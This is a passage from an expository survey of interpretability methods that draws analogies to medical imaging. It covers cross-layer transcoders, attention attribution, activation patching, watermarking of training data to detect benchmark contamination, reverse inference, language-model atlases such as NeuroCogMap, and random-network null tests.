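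### A step missing from a perfect reconstruction

A transcoder can also reproduce every activation correctly and still get the steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It has four inputs and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer combines them.

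The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. According to a blog post on the same experiment, the transcoder reconstructed the network perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A graph built from them would run straight from the inputs to the answer, but the real network fails if someone cuts the connection between its two layers.

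Training encourages this shortcut because it penalises active features, while letting an active feature write to one more layer adds very little penalty. There is indirect evidence of the same shortcut in real models. In Gemma 2 2B, the cross-layer graphs attributed nearly all of the output to features in the first two layers, while graphs from single-layer transcoders spread the attribution fairly evenly across the layers. Nobody knows the true circuits in Gemma, so this doesn't prove that the cross-layer graphs are the wrong ones.

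### Graphs that explain attention

Freezing the attention patterns leaves out a large part of what a transformer does. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph correctly traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the question, but it didn't explain why the model attended to that "B".

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing part. Before a head divides its attention, it gives each earlier token a score, which depends on the token doing the looking (the query side) and the token it might look at (the key side). They split the score into

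attention score = sum over all pairs of (query-side feature × key-side feature × weight) + bias and error terms.

Because the credit goes to pairs, there is no need to divide each product between its two members, which is what the half rule does. The sum is more complex, though, since 100 active features on each side make 10,000 pairs. It also explains only the score, while the attention a token gets depends on the scores of all the other tokens it competes with as well.

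For the World War II question, the important heads responded to key-side features that marked an answer as correct. Kamath and colleagues could change the model's answer by weakening these features at option B and strengthening them at another option. But to track individual heads, they switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so arrows that pass through the feed-forward parts are no longer exact sums.

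Newer graphs replace the attention layers too. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced a public tool for drawing such graphs on Qwen3-1.7B, using "complete replacement models" from the research group OpenMOSS. Each attention feature comes with a list of the feature pairs that explain where it attends. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the older method, with frozen attention and error terms, to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps.

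In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's weights into many simple pieces that add up to the original weights, with an extra piece for whatever is left over. Only a few pieces should be needed on any given input. To test this, they remove the supposedly unneeded pieces in whatever combination changes the output most, and train the pieces until the output is preserved. Unlike a transcoder, the pieces are parts of the actual model. So far the method has worked on a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues also draw attribution graphs between the pieces, but warn that explaining such a graph isn't the same as explaining the computation.

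### Activation patching and causal tracing

Another approach gives up on shares and changes one thing at a time. Activation patching, which swaps activations between runs, would work like this for the question about Dallas:

1. Run the model on "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and record how much higher it scores "Austin" than "Sacramento". Suppose the difference is 4.

2. Run it on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and save all the activations. Suppose the difference is now −4.

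3. Run the Dallas prompt again, but at one layer and token, substitute the activation from the Oakland run. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.

4. Calculate how far the output moved towards the Oakland result. If the difference is now 1, it moved 3 out of a possible 8, or 37.5 percent.

5. Repeat for every layer and token of interest, and draw a map of the results.

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to study how models recall facts, usually works in the opposite direction. The researcher adds noise to the vectors for "Dallas" until the model stops answering correctly, then restores one clean activation at a time. If the noise lowers the probability of "Austin" from 60 to 5 percent and restoring one activation raises it to 38 percent, that activation recovers 33 of the 55 lost percentage points, or 60 percent of the loss.

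These percentages don't have to add up to 100. If the name of the state passes through the same token at layers 10, 11 and 12, patching any one of the three might change the answer completely, for a total of 300 percent. Amounts of tracer can be added because each FDG molecule is in only one pool at a time, but the same information can be present at several layers and be counted at each one.

Using both directions does reveal the difference between OR and AND:

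| Measurement | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Share for each input from integrated gradients | ½ | ½ |
| Output after removing one input from (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Output after restoring one input to (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Removing an input tests whether the output needs it, and restoring it tests whether it is enough by itself. Either input to OR is enough by itself, so a researcher who only removed inputs, one at a time, would conclude that neither matters. AND needs both inputs, so a researcher who only restored them one at a time would wrongly conclude the same. Experimental design also affects results in real networks, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists sensitivity to it among the known weaknesses of activation patching.

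### Backup pathways and the hydra effect

Large networks often contain something like an OR, where either of two paths can be enough to produce the output. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced redundant paths in GPT-2 on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the name of the person receiving something. If two paths each carry the right name, removing one may change very little, even though both were active.

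A backup head can also become active only after another head is removed. Suppose head A adds 3 to the score of the right answer and head B adds 1, for a total of 4. Removing A would lower the score to 1 if B stayed the same. But if B then adds 3, the score falls only to 3, and A looks a third as important as it was. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023. An account based on the original run can't include B's extra 2, because B adds it only after A is removed.

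Kamath and colleagues probably encountered this effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a passage about "Aunt Sally" by repeating the name, and they tried to stop it by altering what certain attention heads responded to. They had to alter roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending to the name, but left closer study to future work.

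Normalisation produces some compensation automatically, without a backup head. In the earlier example of a stream holding 3 and 4, removing the 3 raises the normalised value of the 4 from 1.13 to 1.41. The 4 then has 25 percent more influence on the next part.

Living tissue also compensates, which may complicate experiments such as the one that removed a glucose transporter from mouse astrocytes. But the amounts of FDG still add up to the dose, whichever cells take it up.

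### When interventions agree with the graph

Researchers who use attribution graphs can accept that the balance is artificial and reply that a graph is a source of hypotheses. If it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the original model, it is useful regardless of how its makers divided the credit.

The Dallas question is the best-known example from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues. Their graph had two branches, one from "Dallas" to Texas and one from "capital" to naming a capital, which joined to produce "Austin". They grouped and labelled the features, then suppressed each group in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely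 unchanged. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence for an intermediate step involving Texas. It doesn't confirm the sizes of the arrows, and the researchers also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Arora and colleagues later found similar results in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using neurons instead of transcoder features, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on one way of dividing up the network.

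Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly by comparing the predicted influence of one feature on another with the effect of removing the first. The rank correlation was 0.72. They then made the same changes in the patched replacement and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

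Such predictions held only partly when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the approximate size but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

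## Can training data be labelled and found again in the model?

An injected vector doesn't change a model's weights, so it leaves no trace after the run ends. Training data does change the weights, so a label hidden in the data might still be detectable in the finished model. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, took this idea directly from medical tracers and called their slightly altered images "isotopes". They wanted to let the owner of an image collection find out whether somebody had trained a network on it.

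### A random direction as the label

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features. It then multiplies the features by a weight vector for each class, such as "cat", and picks the class with the highest result. In the simplest version of the method, the features stay fixed and training changes only the weight vectors.

1. The owner chooses a random direction u, a vector with a length of 1, for the class "cat".

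2. The owner adds αu to the features of the cat images, where α sets the strength of the mark.

3. Somebody trains the classifier in the usual way. Training builds the weight vector w for "cat" partly by adding up multiples of the cat features, so w picks up some of u as well.

4. The owner measures the cosine similarity between u and w.

If the network was not trained on the marked images, u is a random direction unrelated to w. Unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √(number of features). With 512 features, the standard deviation is 0.044, so a similarity of 0.1 or more would occur by chance about 1.2 percent of the time, and 0.2 or more two or three times in a million. These probabilities are p-values, the chance of a result at least this strong if the network was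 not trained on the marked images.

Every class gets its own random direction, and a standard formula called Fisher's method combines the evidence:

combined score = −2 × sum of the natural logarithms of the p-values.

Ten classes with a p-value of 0.1 each would prove little separately, but together they give a p-value of about 0.0008.

Sablayrolles and colleagues also tried blending a fixed noise pattern into the images of a class. The trained network was usually more confident about images with the pattern, but other noise of the same kind had the same effect, so the test couldn't show that the network had been trained on this particular pattern.

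### Hiding the mark in the pixels

The owner publishes only images, so the mark has to go into the pixels. Sablayrolles and colleagues adjusted each image's pixels in small steps so that its features, as computed by a network they had already trained, moved towards u. They limited how far any colour value could change and simulated the random cropping that developers usually apply during training. The typical change was about 2 levels on a scale of 255, which people can't see.

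A network trained from scratch also learns new features, whose coordinates may not match those of the marking network. The researchers therefore ran unmarked images through both networks and calculated the linear map that best translated one set of features into the other. They could then compare the translated weights with u.

### How much marked data does it take?

The main experiments used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. When the researchers retrained only the final weight vectors, marking 1 percent of the images gave a p-value of 10⁻³⁸ and lowered accuracy by 0.24 percentage points. Training a whole network from scratch gave weaker but still clear results. The table lists the exponent of each p-value without its minus sign, so 6.9 means 10^(−6.9), or about one in 8 million.

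| Share of images marked | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Network trained to imitate a marked ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 12.3 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 50.2 | 41.2 | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| 10% | 131.1 | 138.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 |
| 20% | over 150 | over 150 | 106.6 | 137.4 |

The researchers made all the marks with a ResNet-18, but the marks carried over to quite different network designs. Two networks trained without marked data gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, neither statistically significant.

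An owner who can't see the weights can instead check whether the network makes smaller errors on marked images than on unmarked ones. This check worked only when at least about 20 percent of the training images carried marks.

### Traces of watermarked text

A language model can watermark the text it writes. In a common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list", a random-looking part of the vocabulary that changes at every step. The model adds a fixed amount to the scores of the green tokens. Adding 3, for example, multiplies a green token's odds relative to a token off the list by about 20. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens and finding more than chance would produce.

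Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested whether a second model picks up this preference from watermarked text. They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, and fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary examples. They then fed the second model watermarked text and counted how many of its top guesses for each next token were green.

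When 5 percent of the training examples were watermarked, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵, even though the test used watermarked text that the second model had never seen. When the researchers tested with the training examples themselves, watermarking 1 percent of them was enough for a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. Tests that relied only on the model's written answers were weaker, and without the original training examples they needed about 10 percent to be watermarked.

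The test can also give false positives. In one version, a model that had never trained on watermarked text gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. The prompts contained watermarked phrases, and a model can repeat such phrases without having learned the watermark. The false positives disappeared when the researchers counted each combination of tokens only once and ignored those already in the prompt.

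### Catching a model that trained on the test

A benchmark is a set of test questions for comparing models, and its scores mean little if a model saw the questions in training. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rephrase the questions in three benchmarks and embed a watermark in the wording. They trained models with 1 billion weights on 10 billion tokens, inserting the questions and answers 0, 4, 8 or 16 times. Each cell below gives the p-value, followed by the accuracy gain in percentage points in brackets.

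| Times inserted | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 0.000002 (+5.1) |
| 8 | 0.000003 (+9.5) | 0.00003 (+9.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+10.2) |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² (+18.2) | below 10⁻¹² (+24.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+23.5) |

Sander and colleagues wrongly describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is clean. Suppose a benchmark's owner tests 1,000 models, one of which was trained on the questions, and flags any model with a p-value below 0.001. About one clean model will be flagged by chance, so a flagged model has roughly an even chance of being clean.

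Other researchers found the method less sensitive. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs of similar length for a model of 1.7 billion weights. A single pass through the marked documents, about 0.005 percent of the training text, left no detectable trace. Eight or 16 passes left a clear trace in models trained from scratch, but a much weaker one in models that started from existing weights. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) reports that a moderate watermark repeated four times gave p-values of 0.61 and 0.13 on two benchmarks, neither statistically significant.

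Kirchenbauer and colleagues also noticed that one of their two secret keys gave high scores even for models that had never seen text marked with it, so they compared each key with a million random ones. A key that ranks 50th out of a million gets a p-value of 0.00005. But the false-positive rate this implies is guaranteed only on average over keys, and an owner usually has just one.

*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu et al., 2026) gives a simple example of this problem in ordinary watermark detection. If 90 percent of keys never accuse human-written text and the other 10 percent wrongly accuse 10 percent of it, the average error rate is 1 percent, but someone who draws a bad key has an error rate of 10 percent. One remedy is to require a much smaller p-value. To keep the overall risk at 1 percent, an owner could allow a 0.5 percent chance of a bad key and a 0.5 percent error rate for the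 other keys. The owner would then accept only p-values below the product of the two, 0.000025.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that measuring how well a model predicts the owner's documents worked better than watermarking. In the hardest fine-tuning case, this method gave a higher score to a model trained on the documents than to one that wasn't in 98 percent of comparisons, compared with 57 percent for the watermark test. But it doesn't produce a p-value by itself, and it needs access to the model's prediction errors. It may also need comparable documents that the model is known not to have seen.

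Some newer marks can be detected from a model's answers alone. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) chose 250 random pairs of words and had GPT-5 edit benchmark questions so that the words in each pair appeared together more often. They fine-tuned four models on the edited questions, asked each for 20,000 new questions and counted the pairs. The test found the mark in 58 of 60 runs at a threshold of 0.05. Another watermark test that used only written answers found it in 10.

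*DyePack* (2025) describes a simpler trap. About 10 percent of the test questions contain a trigger phrase and have a randomly chosen target answer. A model that trained on the test tends to give these answers, while a model that didn't can match them only by luck. With eight triggers and four possible answers to each, a model that never saw the test has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching all eight.

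### Does a stronger mark mean heavier reliance on the data?

These marks are added deliberately, like a dose of FDG, and the people who add them know what to look for. But FDG leaves the blood when it enters a cell, whereas training removes nothing from the data. Any number of models can learn from the same marked file without weakening its mark.

PET infers glucose uptake from tracer uptake by assuming that the two are proportional. The equivalent assumption for marked training data would be that a model learns the mark in proportion to everything else it learns from the data.

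The benchmark experiments offer some support for this, since on a single benchmark the test seems to track how much the model's score was inflated. When models of three sizes each gained about 6 points on MMLU, the test gave similar p-values of around 10⁻⁵, although the smallest model needed 16 insertions to get there and the largest needed four.

The relationship doesn't hold across benchmarks. After eight insertions, accuracy had risen by about 10 points on all three, but the p-values ranged from 0.00003 to below 10⁻¹². This is mainly because a p-value depends on the amount of evidence as well as the strength of the mark. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a model picks green tokens 51 percent of the time. The p-value is about 0.02 over 10,000 guesses and about 0.00003 over 40,000.

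How easily the mark can be detected also depends on how the developer trains the model. In 2024, Sander and colleagues trained models on the same watermarked text with different settings. Their usual settings gave a p-value of about 10⁻³², and a learning rate ten times higher, which makes each adjustment to the weights larger, gave 10⁻⁵⁸. Training a small add-on instead of all the weights gave 10⁻¹¹. For image generators, *SERUM* (2026) reports detection rates between 52 and 97 percent, depending on the generator and how the researchers trained it on marked images.

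Perhaps the clearest evidence that a trace's strength isn't proportional to learning comes from distillation, in which a smaller model trains on a larger one's answers. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights on a larger model's solutions to maths problems. They compared three kinds of watermark, using 1,991 solutions for each. The model with the strongest trace had the lowest accuracy on a separate maths test, 77.7 percent. A model trained on unmarked solutions scored 78.8 percent, and one with a weaker trace scored 81.0 percent. These accuracies are close, so they show only that a stronger trace didn't go with more learning.

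A model may also learn a mark more strongly when it has fewer other useful features to rely on. Sablayrolles and colleagues found that weight vectors aligned more closely with the mark for classes that were harder for the network to classify. Nobody has an equivalent of the lumped constant to correct for such differences.

Even a perfectly calibrated mark would show only that the model had been trained on the marked data. An FDG scan depends on what the brain was doing during the uptake period, but the mark in a trained model stays the same whether the model is answering a question about the marked data or not running at all, so it can't show that the model used that data to produce a particular answer.

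### How marks fade

Further training weakens the trace that watermarked data leaves in a model. In 2024, Sander and colleagues took a model, 10 percent of whose training data was watermarked, and fine-tuned it again on text written by people. The p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, so the trace was weaker but still easy to detect. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that models that had learned to write watermarked text could lose this ability after fine-tuning on ordinary text.

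Mixing marked data with other data also weakens the signal, especially in smaller models. When marked questions made up 3.3 percent of the fine-tuning text, Huang and colleagues detected their word pairs in all four models at the 0.05 threshold. At 0.7 percent, they detected the pairs only in the two larger models, which have 8 and 9 billion weights.

Editing the data before training can remove much of a mark. Huang and colleagues randomly deleted 30 percent of the words in marked questions. The p-value for a green-list watermark rose from about 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.06, while the word pairs remained detectable, with a p-value of 0.007. A developer who wants to hide the use of a benchmark can also rewrite every question or train the model only to produce the answers.

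Watermarked text is also spreading without any plan to trace it. According to Dao and colleagues, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark some of their models' text. OpenAI presented its watermarking as a response to the EU AI Act in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026). As this text reaches the web, a new model trained on ordinary web pages could pick up a company's watermark, even if its developer never deliberately trained on that company's outputs.

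Radioactive decay is much easier to correct for than the fading of a mark in a model, because it happens at the same known rate whatever the patient does. How fast a mark fades depends on the model's later training, which an outside tester usually knows little about.

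## How can a convincing map of a network be wrong?

Many maps of brains and networks label each active part with an interpretation of its signal, such as "language area" or "deception feature". The label can be wrong even when the measurement is accurate.

### Reverse inference

In an imaging experiment, volunteers normally do a task that requires a particular mental process, such as language, and researchers see which brain regions become active. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, named the opposite step reverse inference. Researchers see an active region and conclude that a particular mental process took place. For example, if Broca's area in the left frontal lobe becomes active during a card game, they might conclude that the players were talking to themselves.

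This isn't valid as a deduction, because other processes may activate the same region. It can still provide evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

P(language | active) = P(active | language) × P(language) ÷ P(active).

Poldrack estimated these quantities from a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, using a 20-millimetre cube in Broca's area.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
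|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 19.1 percent of the language comparisons and 8.5 percent of the others, so activity is about 2.3 times as likely when language is involved. By a common convention, a ratio below 3 is weak evidence. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that language was involved should raise that to 69 percent after seeing the activity. For a card game, a starting probability of 10 percent might be more reasonable, and the same activity would raise it only to 20 percent.

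A smaller region gave better evidence. The ratio was 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube. What is usually called Broca's area is about the size of a 28-millimetre cube. Poldrack also warned that the database sorted experiments into coarse categories such as "language" and "attention", which may not match how the brain divides its work.

One well-known reverse inference that failed involved the anterior cingulate cortex. *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts how many published papers took activity there as a sign of mental conflict, until researchers showed that effort activates the area without any conflict. It also argues that some researchers overreacted by rejecting every reverse inference. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* recommends combining many studies, because activity in a single study may reflect little more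 than the task its designers chose.

The same arithmetic applies to a network. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers are deceptive, and a feature labelled "deception" is active in 80 percent of the deceptive answers and 5 percent of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the feature will be active in 80 deceptive ones and 495 honest ones, so an answer that activates it has only a 14 percent chance of being deceptive. Researchers can at least measure the 5 percent rate precisely by running the model on as many honest answers as they like, whereas Poldrack had to rely on experiments other people had published.

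### A model that resembles the brain

A reverse inference can also start from a resemblance between two systems. Binz and colleagues made a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and they reported that its activations were more aligned with human brain activity after fine-tuning. They tested this with the two-step task, a game in which a first choice leads, with some randomness, to a second choice that may earn a reward. A simple regression on Centaur's activations predicted the activity of brain regions in people playing the game, with a peak correlation of about 0.37.

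Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that such a result does not show that the model works as the brain does. The model and the volunteers faced the same sequence of choices and rewards, so their internal states could vary together even if they processed the game quite differently.

Da Pelo and colleagues showed how easily high correlations can arise. They asked three general-purpose language models, none of them trained for the task, to play the game and write down a plausible activity level for each of 14 brain regions at each of 300 decisions. The average correlation with the human values was 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1.

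The numbers are weaker evidence against Centaur than they look. The instructions included an example of a human activity profile, and a model could have done well by repeating it. If three regions usually have levels of 5, 1 and 3, writing "5, 1, 3" every time gives a high correlation across regions but no information about any particular decision. The regression on Centaur's activations had to predict how each region's activity varied, which is much harder. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge both points and say that the two sets of correlations aren't comparable. Their experiment does show that correlation across regions is a very easy test to pass.

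Their behavioural comparison has a similar weakness. General-purpose models given information about the game's rewards predicted human choices nearly as well as Centaur did, with an average error of 0.54 for the best of them against Centaur's 0.51. But when Da Pelo and colleagues removed the information about the current round's reward, the error of the two models they retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, compared with 0.69 for random guessing.

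### Atlases of language models

Some researchers now divide whole language models into named regions, as neuroscientists have done with the cortex. The most ambitious of these atlases is probably NeuroCogMap, built mainly for Google's Gemma2-2B. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), Sun, Lu and colleagues extracted features with sparse autoencoders and grouped those that responded to similar tasks into 270 "parcels", with names such as Contradiction Analysis, Country Identification and Legal-Moral Evaluation.

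If the names came only from the texts that activate each parcel, using them to explain the model's behaviour would be pure reverse inference. Sun, Lu and colleagues went further and tested the atlas in several ways:

- They used each parcel's description to predict which new texts would activate it most. The predictions were better than those from random groups of features, single neurons or lists of keywords.
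- They altered each parcel's activity on 100 examples and checked whether the output changed in the way its name suggested. Parcels that passed this test more often also tended to change the output more.
- They suppressed the parcels most strongly linked to an ability, such as language understanding. The probability of the correct answer fell more than when they suppressed unrelated parcels.
- They compared parcel activity in good and bad answers, then strengthened or weakened parcels to correct the bad ones. The share of harmful requests from a standard test set that Gemma2-2B refused rose from 38.3 to 98.6 percent.

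These interventions are good evidence that the parcels affect the output and that some affect particular abilities more than others. They are weaker evidence that the parcels' names describe what they do. Strengthening the Legal-Moral Evaluation parcel could increase refusals by making the model weigh the morality of a request, or just by promoting words such as "I can't". Testing only harmful requests can't distinguish these explanations, but adding harmless requests about legal and moral questions might.

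The atlas is also better at recognising some failures than others. A detector based on it separated refusals from failures to refuse almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where guessing scores 0.5. For false answers, it scored only 0.68 in Gemma2-2B and 0.84 in the larger Gemma2-9B-IT. Sun, Lu and colleagues describe a false answer as a breakdown between named systems for retrieving and checking facts, but with a score of 0.68, many false answers could have other causes.

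They also used the parcels to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. The average correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.37 for more conventional language-model features and 0.12 for a baseline that used only word rate. The improvement over conventional features is real but modest, and Da Pelo and colleagues' objection applies to any claim that it shows the model and the brain work alike.

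A map of a network can be useful even if nobody knows what each part does. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) treat the outputs of a model's layers as if they were fMRI signals and use a standard neuroscience method to find 64 groups of neurons that are active together. They then compare how the groups' activity rises and falls in two models on the same texts, to check whether one company has copied another's model. The best-matching groups in LLaMA2-7B and its chat version had a correlation of 0.95. This score is the largest of 64 × 64 = 4,096 correlations and can be high by luck, so they also require the match to hold across most of the texts.

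### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 differed at a threshold of p < 0.001, and some of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain.

A threshold of 0.001 lets through about one voxel in a thousand by chance, so a scan of 8,064 voxels should produce about eight false results. Researchers can correct for this by making the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the overall threshold by the number of tests, so 0.05 would become about 0.000006 per voxel. When Bennett and colleagues applied standard corrections, no active voxels remained. Many studies published at the time had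 not corrected for multiple tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025, applies the lesson to networks. In place of the salmon, it uses BERT, a language model from Google, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence, and looked for correlations between the main directions of variation in each layer and whether the review was positive or negative. Many correlations in this untrained network passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

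A correction for multiple tests would remove most or all of those correlations, as it did for the salmon. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a label from activations, on the random network, and the probe did better than guessing on sentences it hadn't seen. No statistical correction will remove that result, because the activations do contain the information. A random network turns "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different vectors, and a probe can learn which vectors go with good reviews.

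The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can fail. Each has a counterpart in medical imaging:

| Failure | Example in a network | Example in imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the random seed, or comes from many uncorrected tests | The salmon's active voxels |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly | One pool stands for a mixture of grey and white matter |
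| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Several sets of rate constants fit the same curve |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read a concept, and the researcher reports that the network computes it | A rise in the BOLD signal becomes a rise in oxygen use |

### Random guessing and random networks

The usual baseline for a probe is guessing, which is right 50 percent of the time on a question with two equally common answers. Suppose a probe is right 72 percent of the time on a trained network and 68 percent on the same network with random weights. Training accounts for only 4 of the 22 points by which the probe beats guessing on the trained network. The other 18 come from the input words and the probe, so comparing the probe only with guessing would overstate the effect of training.

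*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a test. The researchers randomise the network many times, repeat the whole analysis on each copy, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.01. If seven of them match the trained network, the p-value is 8 ÷ 101, or about 0.08.

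The paper reports three such tests, each with 100 random networks. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies. The last test was of whether a small model, Pythia-160m, represents where places are. A probe on the vectors for the place names, before any layer had processed them, accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing those vectors through random layers reduced this to 38 percent. The final layers of the trained model were clearly better than the random ones, so training had added some knowledge of geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

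A layer that fails the test may still contain plenty of information about the label, because failing shows only that training hasn't made that information easier to read. Other null models include shuffled labels, which test whether the activations contain any information about the labels, and a single randomised layer, which tests whether that layer matters. A partly trained network can show when during training an effect appeared.

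Some findings pass easily, including the activation plateaus, which random networks don't have.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders do less well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. To measure how interpretable the features were, they had Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each sampled feature from texts that activate it. They then gave the model more texts with some tokens marked and asked whether the marked tokens matched the description.

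In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so repeats of a word had nothing in common, and the scores fell almost to chance. The interpretable features of random networks therefore seem to come from the text itself. Most words are rare, so a list of which words are present is already sparse, and random layers may preserve much of that structure.

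Features from trained and random networks did differ in how many tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, as features became less tied to particular words, but stayed low in random networks. A feature for the word "Paris" is easy to describe and gets a high score, but it shows nothing about what the network has learned.

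The result was weaker in the smallest models, where random networks scored noticeably worse than trained ones. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of one-layer transformers that also found a clear difference. In another study they cite, autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because useful concepts in chess, such as a knight fork, may be less sparse than words. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that the features of trained networks are meaningful, not that those features are meaningless.

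*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reverses the experiment. It keeps the trained language model but sets key components of the autoencoder to random values, freezes them, and compares the result with fully trained autoencoders. One version, Soft-Frozen, accounted for as much of the variation in the activations as a fully trained autoencoder of the common ReLU type, and only 6 percent less than the fully trained version of its own design. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses. NeuroCogMap builds its parcels from autoencoder features, so it would be useful to know how many convincing parcels the same procedure finds in a random network.

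### Information that can be decoded and information that is used

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may never use it. For example, a probe can probably recover sentence length from a model that is judging whether a review is positive, even if length has no effect on the judgement. Similarly, the bladder is bright on most FDG scans because the kidneys pass FDG into the urine, not because the bladder is burning glucose.

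To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to remove it and see whether the output changes. One method, amnesic probing, erases the directions a probe relies on and then runs the rest of the network. If the output stays the same, the network probably didn't need the information in that form, although a backup pathway could be compensating.

A linear probe can also miss information that the next layer can use. Suppose two activations hold a and b, each 0 or 1, and the next layer's task depends on whether they differ. No linear probe can read this from the two numbers, because no straight line separates the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). The next layer can still compute it with a couple of neurons. A researcher who trusted the probe would wrongly conclude that the information was missing.

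### Several explanations that fit equally well

Different explanations of a network can pass the same intervention test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a very small network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B. The output is 1 if either unit is 1.

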